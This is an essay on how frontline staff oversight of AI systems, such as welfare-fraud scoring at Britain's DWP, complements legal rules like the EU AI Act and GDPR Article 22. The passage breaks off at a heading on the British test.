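# How frontline staff oversight of AI systems complements legal regulation

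## What are frontline oversight and legal regulation of AI?

In frontline oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), employees check an AI system's output as part of their ordinary work. A caseworker, nurse, recruiter, content moderator or software engineer receives a score, draft or recommendation and decides what to do with it. These *frontline staff* use or supervise the system every day, and most of them neither built nor chose it. Legal regulation is the set of general rules that legislatures, regulators and courts make for AI systems, mostly in advance. These rules apply mainly to *providers*, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own names, and *deployers*, which use the systems in their own work and usually employ the frontline staff.

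It is an open question how far the judgement of frontline staff makes up for what the law lacks in individual decisions, and how far the law provides what staff need to exercise that judgement. Welfare benefits are a good place to start, because agencies already use AI to pick out suspicious claims, and a wrong decision can leave someone without money for rent.

### A flagged payment

Suppose an AI system at a benefits agency in the European Union marks a claimant's payment, due in three days, as a high fraud risk, and an officer must decide whether to stop it. The flag is a statistical estimate based on the claim's resemblance to earlier claims that staff judged fraudulent. That resemblance is some reason to look at the claim, but it doesn't prove that the claimant lied. The claim may involve an honest mistake or no mistake at all. In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia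 have invested in AI that flags problems in food-assistance cases. Blake points out in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the official error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and that most errors are unintentional.

The officer can accept the flag and stop the money. She can look further by ringing the claimant or asking for a bank statement. She can *override* the system, which means rejecting or changing its output, here by letting the payment go out. She can *escalate*, which means passing her concern to someone with more authority. The concern may be about this claimant, or about the system if this is the fifth flag in a week on somebody who has just moved house. She can also ask the agency to stop using the system, though she probably cannot stop it herself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of authority in a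 hospital, where a radiologist overrides a single AI finding, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

Her *discretion* is the freedom the rules leave her to choose among these courses using her own judgement. A hazard in all of them is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system failed to flag.

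Britain has a working system close to this one. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a machine-learning model that scores these requests before payment and refers the riskiest to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Over three years, staff turned down only around 7,000 requests that the model rated high-risk, directly saving under £5 million, according to a DWP letter to Parliament.

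In a written answer of October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood said that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model triggers a review before money goes out, which has milder consequences than a fraud referral.

### What the law has settled before the officer decides

Some uses of AI are unlawful however carefully an officer works. The EU's AI Act has banned "social scoring" since 2 February 2025, and the ban reaches some welfare-fraud systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a welfare agency's tool that estimates fraud from data such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. The agency may use lawfully collected data that bear on the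 benefit. The Commission reads the ban as also covering scores that staff combine with their own assessment, provided the score plays a sufficiently important role in the final decision. The ban binds both providers and deployers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also found that no regulator had yet announced any action under it.

A lawful fraud-scoring tool may still count as *high-risk* under the EU AI Act, which attaches special duties to such systems. The high-risk class includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. According to *Recital 58*, this is because claimants depend on these payments and are in a weak position relative to the authority. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, including human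 oversight, to 2 December 2027.

The law also largely settles liability in advance, though this is done more by national law than by the AI Act, and claims are usually brought against the organisation. In the United States, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues disputes over algorithmic decisions, includes a case against the agency that ended with $20 million for claimants and a separate, continuing case against the system's vendors.

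The British arrangements give claimants fairly little notice. The DWP's general privacy policy tells them that the department may use AI on their data to detect fraud, but it does not tell them why an employee is examining their request. The DWP states that claimants can challenge all payment decisions in the standard way, with no separate process for those that began with the model. A claimant who is refused an advance can also ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying claim.

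The law can even remove one of the officer's options. Under a British act of 2025, banks must flag accounts that receive benefits and seem to break the rules on savings or time abroad. The DWP issued the first notice requiring this in October 2026, and its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* stresses that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. Officials must make further enquiries before they decide on entitlement, according to UKNIP's *New DWP bank checks begin for three benefits*. They therefore cannot stop a payment because of a flag alone. Staff still decide how thoroughly to investigate and how to judge what they find.

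### Gate, switch and appeal

People often describe an officer like this as a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers two importantly different jobs. The same officer could see the same flag on the same screen in both, but in one the agency stops Friday's payment only if she confirms the flag, while in the other the system stops it automatically unless she objects by Thursday.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without her contribution, she is *in the loop*, and they compare her to a gate. If the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them, she is *on the loop*, and they compare her to a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although a well-known scale of automation puts them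 on neighbouring levels, suggesting that the second only gives the machine a little more authority.

The difference determines who loses out when an officer has more flags than she can review. Suppose ninety arrive and she has time for thirty. If she is a gate, sixty flagged payments go out unexamined, and the agency may lose money to fraud. If she is a switch, sixty people lose their payment without anyone having looked at their cases. A gate can also delay payments, as in Britain, where a flagged advance waits for an employee to review it. That delay has so far been short. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives a median wait of one day for flagged requests that staff then approved, against same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had picked out.

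A gate fails as a check when an officer who must click "confirm" on every case does so without reading, even though no decision goes through without her click. For this reason, Baum and Laux contrast two European rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a perfunctory gate might satisfy that wording. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which in their view calls for a switch and someone with the preparation and power to use it. They conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a nominal gate.

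That seems right, but a switch has its own weakness, since nothing forces the person to use it. From outside, an attentive overseer who finds no fault looks much like one who has stopped paying attention. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening changes nothing about that decision. The value of watching is that the overseer would have stopped a faulty decision.

A *reviewer on appeal* falls outside their taxonomy, which covers only systems in operation. The reviewer becomes involved after the decision has taken effect, and only if the claimant complains. The reviewer may have more time than the officer, more distance from the system, and evidence that the claimant has since found. But the reviewer never sees the cases of claimants who give up, or fraudulent claims that the system missed and the agency paid. Even if an appeal succeeds, the money arrives late, which is a serious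 problem for an advance meant to cover the weeks before a first payment.

One person can hold two of these positions at once. For example, the officer who confirms each stop may also have instructions to notice when the system is going wrong. Baum and Laux don't consider this contradictory, but they see a conflict, because someone the process needs in order to run is part of it and may lose the distance that oversight requires. Long use of a system can also weaken independence. In their example, an intensive-care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she now recognises danger in the system's terms, even when she overrules it. They propose placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the work so that disagreements between staff and independent benchmarks become visible.

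The DWP's approach is more drastic. It gives staff a mixture of high-risk and control-group requests without risk ratings, and doesn't tell them that a model made the referral. Employees can hardly defer to a score they don't know exists, but they also can't knowingly override the model or report that it keeps flagging the wrong people. The DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", and it may be a good safeguard for an individual request. But by Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer must be in a position to monitor the system consciously, so these employees are not overseers.

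### Frontline and institutional oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as the deliberate assignment of people to monitor a system and intervene when it creates risks. They divide it into layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight examines performance across many cases and leads to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Frontline oversight is almost entirely real-time. Managers, developers, auditors and regulators carry out the rest, which is called *institutional oversight*. They act on systems and organisations and seldom see a claimant's file.

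The DWP's own figures show why a large agency needs both. Its analysts compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25 and how often those flags were correct. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and the share of correct flags was about the same for both groups. An employee working through requests one at a time could not have seen these patterns, especially without knowing which requests the model had sent. Managers decided to retrain the model and keep it running in the meantime. No frontline employee had the authority to make either decision.

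Yet this kind of institutional oversight is limited by the quality of individual frontline judgements. The analysis counted a flag as "correct" when an employee declined the payment. If staff were too quick to refuse some group of claimants, the model's flags on that group would look more accurate than they were. The department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, which helps it estimate how much fraud the model misses, but the same staff judge those requests.

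Outside bodies also monitor the department. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined the model in a report on the DWP's accounts (UKAuthority, *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*). After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

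Courts can go further and remove a system's legal basis. A Dutch court did so in 2020, when it held that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, caution that the immediate effects were limited because the court ruled only on the circumstances of that case.

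Institutions also decide how much work reaches the front line. The DWP is testing a second model, which would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff still making every decision. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites Administrative Fairness Lab research which found that only 21 per cent of these reviews identify a payment error. A good caseworker can quickly and politely clear claimants whose payments are correct, but only the department can decide to review fewer of them.

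## What can each do that the other cannot?

An officer who handles individual claims can protect a claimant immediately, but she cannot take a bad system out of use, and her employer can overrule her. A legislature can ban the system and bind the employer, but it does not review individual claims.

### Things that take a law

If the officer thinks a fraud score is unfair to people who have married foreigners, she can disregard it in her own cases, but her colleagues will go on using it. A ban like the EU's on social scoring covers all staff in every agency, and it applies before anyone loses money. Legislators can also set duties in advance that no single employee could carry out, such as testing a system before use.

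The law matters most when the employer doesn't want to listen to its staff. In *Accountability infrastructures*, a review of research on how organisations meet outside rules, Huising and Silbey find that employers often spread the daily work of compliance among staff without giving them the knowledge, authority or time to do it. Workers on the shop floor may lack the job security to question a practice that breaks the rules. If senior people reverse the decisions of compliance staff, the whole arrangement becomes only for show. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo had extensive compliance systems, yet both evaded the law in a centrally organised way. Frontline staff can't fix this by using good judgement, because the problem lies above them.

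A caseworker cannot award damages. Michigan's claimants got their $20 million through the courts, and the process was slow. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces six American welfare systems and finds that the single administrative decision to switch on MiDAS, the Michigan system, took nine years to reverse.

General rules also make it easier to treat like cases alike. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how a Dutch patrol officer used to stop a speeding driver and decide whether a warning was enough, based partly on the impression the driver made. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences into administrative law with fixed fines, and cameras took over most of the detection. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was then the same whatever impression the driver made.

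### Things that take a person

The Dutch reform also had a drawback. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. The new law didn't allow such reductions, and the collection agency had no means of making them. A camera's record of a number plate and a speed doesn't show whether the sign was there.

A benefits officer can often learn facts about a claimant that the database doesn't record. If she calls about two conflicting addresses, for example, she may learn that one is a refuge the claimant has fled to. She can also act faster. Passing a law takes months or years, and even retraining a model takes time, but an officer with authority to release a payment can do so in one phone call.

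It is harder to say how well staff detect new kinds of error. Analysts can find patterns that no single employee would see, as they did with the British model, but they need many finished cases first. A frontline employee may become suspicious after five odd cases. She may be wrong about what they mean, but her suspicion is still useful if an analyst can check it. That requires a way to escalate it and someone willing to receive it.

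### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal theorists describe this trade-off as one between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when officials decide what the law requires. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule* before people act, as in "nobody may drive faster than 100 kilometres an hour". With a *standard*, such as "nobody may drive at an unreasonable speed", a judge or other official decides the content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply because each person has to work out what they require. Since people can find out fairly cheaply what a rule demands, their conduct is more likely to match it.

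A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times and lawmakers understand it well enough to settle it. AI systems produce some situations like this and others that are rare or poorly understood. Lawmakers can sensibly require agencies to keep a record of each automated decision, but a list of every way a fraud model might misclassify a claim would be out of date before they finished it.

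Rules also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others. A rule that stops payment to anyone who has moved twice in a year would cut off an evicted tenant but not a fraudster who hasn't moved. Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate question from timing, since lawmakers can write rules as simple or as elaborate as they like. They could add an exception for evicted tenants, but only if they anticipated the problem.

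Frontline staff don't quite fit this scheme. Kaplow's judge reviews past conduct. An officer who must decide whether a suspicion is "reasonable" gives the standard its content on the spot, before any judge has considered it, and hundreds of her colleagues separately do the same.

### From the counter to the code

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of frontline work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). *Street-level bureaucrats* are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. They never have enough time for every case, and the rules leave gaps, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis quote him as saying that policy is made in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

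Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers then moved much of this discretion elsewhere. Their main example is the Dutch student grant. Officials once decided who was gifted enough and poor enough to receive one. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But to automate one step, the agency had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the clerks'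 jobs started to disappear.

Bovens and Zouridis call the button-pressing and typing stage a *screen-level bureaucracy* and the last stage a *system-level bureaucracy*. System designers, legal staff and IT experts still had to turn vague statutory phrases into conditions that a computer could test. They built into the student-finance software an interpretation of the law on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis argue that these people have taken over the street-level bureaucrat's role in shaping policy, although they never handle individual cases.

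The argument concerns large agencies that process thousands of cases under "if this, then that" laws. It leaves open whether the same applies to teaching, nursing or policing. Within those agencies, the trend continued. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. But it also cites research in which operational staff kept some freedom of choice, though it had become harder to see. Where the law is complicated, for instance, staff can still influence the outcome through how they enter the data.

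They observe that software increasingly determines which cases reach people, even where people still make the decisions. Employees who handle British advances, for instance, have discretion over the requests the model refers to them but little over those it passes. Machine learning also makes the designers' choices harder to find. Somebody had at least written down the condition in the student-grant software. The designers of a fraud model choose its training data and the score at which it flags a case, but nobody writes the resulting rule in words.

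### Why leniency is hard to code

An official could soften a rule for one person. Dedyaev argues that once the rule is in software, softening it requires redesigning the system. A redesign takes longer than an official's decision and needs a budget.

Dedyaev combines this asymmetry with a second one. Agencies can easily count the money they have saved and the violations they have detected, and politicians can use those numbers within a budget cycle. It is much harder to show that a crisis was prevented. Ordinary political pressure therefore pushes welfare systems towards control, and moving them back takes a lawsuit, a statute or a scandal. Dedyaev compares this to a ratchet. The exception among the six cases is a programme in Los Angeles County that uses a similar predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If that model picks the wrong person, the government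 bears the consequences, whereas in Michigan the wrongly accused claimant did. Dedyaev considers this difference decisive.

Six cases can show how such a ratchet works, but not how common it is. The first asymmetry is also less one-sided than it looks, because officials make rules stricter as well as more lenient. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. A redesign, when it finally comes, also helps everyone with the same problem, including people who would never have met a kind official. But it may not correct earlier errors. Zouridis and colleagues found that when Dutch officials retracted a decision that the system had stored as a code, they could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong.

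Dedyaev doubts that giving the officer an override is a sufficient remedy, although it formally restores the individual exception. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and that a reviewer may legitimize the output instead of correcting it.

### The case against discretion

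Perhaps officials should not be able to make exceptions. An official who can bend a rule for a sympathetic claimant can also bend it against an unsympathetic one, and neither claimant may ever find out. Dutch grants officials had an informal understanding that girls should get less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. This was the kind of policy-making Lipsky described, and no parliament had voted for it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems fully supported them. In later work with van Eck, they conclude that automation has made large agencies fairer and more efficient in many respects, although it has become harder to do justice to unusual cases.

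Defenders of discretion can reply that designers make hidden policy too, and that a designer's mistake affects everyone the system handles. In both agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied, even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules through decades of accumulated code. Equal treatment also depends on having the relevant facts. A driver who broke a rule because a sign was missing and a driver who ignored a visible sign are different cases, even if the camera's records match.

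I find the reply persuasive about the traffic sign, but it does nothing for the girls.

If a programmer had coded the sewing rule, a court could have struck it out for all the girls at once. Instead, each girl would have had to discover the practice and challenge it separately. Discretion therefore needs its own controls, and Dutch administrative law had already developed several, including a superior's signature, internal legal checks and appeals. With such controls, discretion seems worth keeping where the relevant facts vary in ways that databases do not record. It is hard to defend elsewhere. Adjusting child benefit when a child turns six, for example, does not require an officer's judgement.

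AI is now spreading into harder areas of government decision-making. *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design* identifies this as the most worrying feature of government AI, because the law has long tolerated incomplete accountability there. An agency that replaces an officer's judgement in these areas may be replacing judgement that courts never supervised very closely.

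### Making employers plan their own controls

Legislators can require an organisation to plan its own controls and then hold it to the plan, which is a middle option between setting detailed rules and leaving the organisation full discretion. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this approach in 2003 as *management-based regulation*. It requires a firm to study its own risks, write procedures to deal with them and check that the procedures work. More conventional regulation prescribes a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a limit on emissions. The EU AI Act takes the management-based approach in part, since providers of high-risk systems will have to run their own risk-management process.

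Silbey's *Why do laws need to be practical?* describes an American research university that she calls Eastern. Inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency spent five days there and recorded over 3,000 violations. Both sides considered all but one of them minor, and Eastern had a low accident rate and no toxic spills. The inspectors' main complaint was inconsistency. One laboratory was a model of good practice, another was littered with uncapped chemical bottles, and nobody could say who was responsible for either. In a settlement recorded in 2001, the university agreed to build a safety management system within five years, although such settlements normally allow only one year.

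The university's safety staff then varied the details to suit each department. Chemists accepted the new requirements as part of doing chemistry, while biologists saw them as one more outside constraint that they could delegate. Both departments complied, and Silbey credits the willingness to adapt. The federal agency had forced a change that the university had not made by itself, and people who knew the laboratories made the change workable. But this was one university with a cooperative administration, and a hostile employer might have produced only paperwork.

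Wider evidence comes from only a few empirical studies, according to *Organizational trust and the limits of management based regulation*, which quotes a finding that the mandatory form "appears to have the clearest and strongest effects". This suggests that even self-designed controls work better when the law requires them.

### Four levers at the coalface

When an organisation has a legal duty, someone has to turn it into habits. Huising and Silbey (2018), in *From Nudge to Culture and Back Again*, call this *coalface governance*, after the part of a mine where coal is cut. They reject treating a firm as a single actor that either obeys or disobeys, and identify four levers, ranging from the individual to the whole organisation, that organisations use to encourage compliance on the front line.

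A *nudge* influences individuals by changing how a choice appears. The Behavioural Insights Team's *EAST for Safety* (2019) describes a Chinese garment factory that put stickers of gold coins, a symbol of good fortune, on its floor. Workers then threw less waste there. In a benefits office, a nudge might be a screen that prompts the officer for her own assessment before displaying the fraud score. Nudges are cheap, but Silbey warns that studies of their effect on compliance don't support clear predictions.

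*Bureaucracy* covers roles, rules and procedures. A hospital uses this lever when it allows only a clinical lead to suspend an AI tool. This is the easiest lever for a legislature to use, because a statute can require a named overseer and an inspector can check that one exists. It also produces overseers who approve everything without scrutiny.

*Relational governance* works through networks of people. For *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied it among laboratory safety staff for six years. They found that a gap between written procedure and actual practice kept reopening, because the people who design a system can't anticipate everything practical work demands. Staff managed the gap by talking openly about where practice departed from the rules, inquiring beyond the limits of their own jobs, combining differing accounts of a problem, and working out practical accommodations.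 In a related account, safety coordinators felt isolated until they began to meet regularly and found that others had already tried solutions to their problems. Benefits officers could compare strange flags in the same way. An officer who has seen only two may dismiss them, but ten officers and a data analyst who have seen twenty between them would have reason to investigate.

Something similar already happens in American hospitals, though more among specialists than nurses. *Governance from Below*, presented in August 2026, examines experts who put medical AI into use where federal law is unclear about whether the software counts as a medical device. If a hospital classes a project as "quality improvement" instead of research, the project also gets less ethical review than usual. The experts fill these gaps by borrowing solutions from neighbouring fields. Their work shows that staff can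 supply standards before the law does, but a hospital without such experts would have no standards from either source.

*Culture* consists of shared assumptions and values, and the objects that express them. Eastern's chemists and biologists had the same legal duties but understood them differently. Software teams that use AI to write code could differ in the same way. One team might see close reading of that code as part of engineering, while another treats it as a formality for whoever is free. A manager can order the second team to review the code but cannot order it to believe that reviewing matters.

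How staff respond to regulation depends partly on what they think of the regulator. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, found that people within the same organisation may see the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how much contact they have with it.

### When nobody upstairs is listening

Almond and Gray (2017) point out in *Frontline Safety* that most compliance with workplace safety rules takes place with no regulator present. When inspectors visit, they tend to meet the managers who handle relations with the regulator. Workers who face the risk every day have useful local knowledge, but they struggle to convince their superiors to trust it, and many become reluctant to speak up. Middle managers can make it easier or harder for these workers to raise concerns and be believed.

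*Frontline safety* is Almond and Gray's name for an approach that studies regulation as frontline workers experience it. Its researchers disagree about whether accidents can be avoided. "High reliability" theorists believe that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology safely, while "normal accident" theorists hold that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Some writers welcome the sharing of regulatory responsibility with workplaces, while others see it as a way of shifting blame onto workers. Less openly, researchers also disagree about whether law is chiefly a tool for changing behaviour or something whose meaning people create in their daily work.

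The dispute about blame applies most directly to AI. An officer who gets ninety flags, has time to review thirty and is named in her job description as the safeguard has the responsibility without the means. Almond and Gray argue for more structured channels between the front line and the rest of the organisation, and think researchers have neglected organised labour, including safety representatives and committees. Legislators can require such channels. The law would then not only fill gaps that staff leave but also help them get what they know to someone who can act on it.

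The comparison with workplace safety is limited because a benefits officer who reports a faulty model is protecting strangers rather than herself. She may have less reason to persist when her manager dismisses the problem than a machine operator who reports a missing guard to protect her own hands.

### When rules and judgement compete

Detailed rules can leave staff with nothing to judge. The Dutch grants officials lost their discretion gradually, as each automated step required another standard category. Huising and Silbey describe a related habit in centralised compliance systems, where managers who discover a deviation tend to add a rule to catch the next one. The extra rules burden the people who were already doing well and rarely change the others. A longer checklist may take up the time an officer reviewing AI flags would have spent ringing the claimant.

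Employers can also use a person to avoid a rule. European data protection law targets solely automated decisions, so an agency has a reason to place an employee, even one who changes nothing, between the system and the claimant. The agency can then say that a human decided, and the claimant may lose a legal protection even though the employee was supposed to add protection. Lawmakers can prevent this by considering how much the system's score influences the decision, as the European Commission does with social scoring.

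## What does the law require of the people who oversee AI systems?

The law requires almost nothing of the individual employee. Under the EU AI Act, the organisation that makes a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses the system must choose, train and support those people. Under data protection law, a claimant's rights also depend on whether a person really took part in the decision.

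### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it with an interface and other tools that let people oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider must also work out suitable oversight measures before selling the system or putting it into service. It can build these measures into the product or leave them for the deployer to carry out. For instance, it might specify that a second officer should review any stopped payment above a certain sum.

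The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
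- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

A benefits officer who understands the system's limitations might know that it does badly with people who have just moved house. If she can override it, she can release a payment it has withheld. The words "appropriate and proportionate" seem to let an agency give the officer the power to override the system and give a head of service the stop button that halts it.

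The item on automation bias is weaker than the others because a provider must help overseers stay aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that they resist it.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Benefits systems have no such requirement. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

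It isn't yet clear how an inspector would decide whether people can oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the officer's screen has an override button. To learn whether officers use it when they should, someone would have to show them flags known to be wrong and count how many they catch.

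### What the employer must supply

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. In a benefits office, competence would presumably include knowing the rules on entitlement, and training would cover what the fraud score measures and how often it is wrong. An officer who needs her manager's permission to release a payment has little authority. Support could mean having enough time, or a data analyst to ring. But the Act sets no maximum caseload and lets the deployer organise its own resources. An agency that sends an officer ninety flags when she has time for thirty may be failing to support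 her, but a regulator would have to base that argument on the general word "support" alone.

The agency must also watch how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

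These duties depend on what the agency knows, and the officer may learn of a problem before the agency does. Suppose she reports that the system keeps flagging people who have just moved, and her manager files the report and forgets it. The agency may then have had reason to suspend the system but not done so. However, Article 26 doesn't require the agency to set up an internal channel for such reports, and a deployer without one could plausibly say it was never told of the problem.

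Several of the remaining duties help people outside the office. The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months so that a reviewer can reconstruct a decision. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. It must also tell claimants when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. British claimants learn less than this about the advances model.

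An employer has a similar duty to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, for example to evaluate their performance. An officer who reads scores about claimants isn't obviously "subject to" the system that produces them, so the duty may not cover her.

### Why the overseer herself has no duty

Both articles refer to the overseer only as someone organisations must equip. The Act's penalties apply to infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. An officer who fails to catch a wrong flag has not broken the AI Act. Her agency cannot meet its own obligations just by writing "responsible for human oversight" into her job description. If the agency built the fraud model itself and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

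An overseer can still be held accountable under other law. Her contract may allow her employer to discipline her for carelessness, and a nurse or doctor also answers to a professional body. Whether the law protects an employee who refuses to follow a system is a separate question, and Articles 14 and 26 give her no direct protection.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk fields, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.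 In the summer of 2026, the law blog Data Protection Report wrote that most member states were not on track to establish their regulators by the August deadline.

Older systems get more time, and some may never come under the rules. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the date also covers later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore use a recruitment tool released in 2027 for years without any duty under Article 26 to train the people who check its rankings. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits officer working with an older fraud-detection model might not have the Act's guarantee of authority and support until then.

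One duty towards staff already applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The amended article requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", so they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union says it relaxed the duty because the original version burdened employers, especially small ones.

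The amendment did not change Article 26, so from the later dates, overseers of high-risk systems must still have the training they need. Until then, an agency that offers its officers a sensible general course on AI has probably met Article 4, even if some of them still cannot interpret a fraud score afterwards.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already applies to the officer's work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines a solely automated decision as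 one made by technical means "without meaningful human involvement".

Europe's data protection regulators issued joint guidelines in 2018 to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by using a nominal reviewer. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her poorly. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave only a general outline and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

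The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have had to explain it to the woman.

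So a decision can count as automated even if someone at the bank formally made it. The Court didn't specify how often people must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it. The case also involved two separate organisations, one that produced the score and one that made the decision. When a benefits agency does both, it is more natural to examine its officer's review, but the Court's reasoning suggests a judge would look at how far the score determined the outcome in practice.

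Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because its systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority found no human involvement in those decisions, and that the case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers. Uber called the fine disproportionate and, according to Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026), said that people now take part in such decisions. Adding a person is the obvious remedy, but it helps drivers only if that person can and does change decisions.

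### The British test

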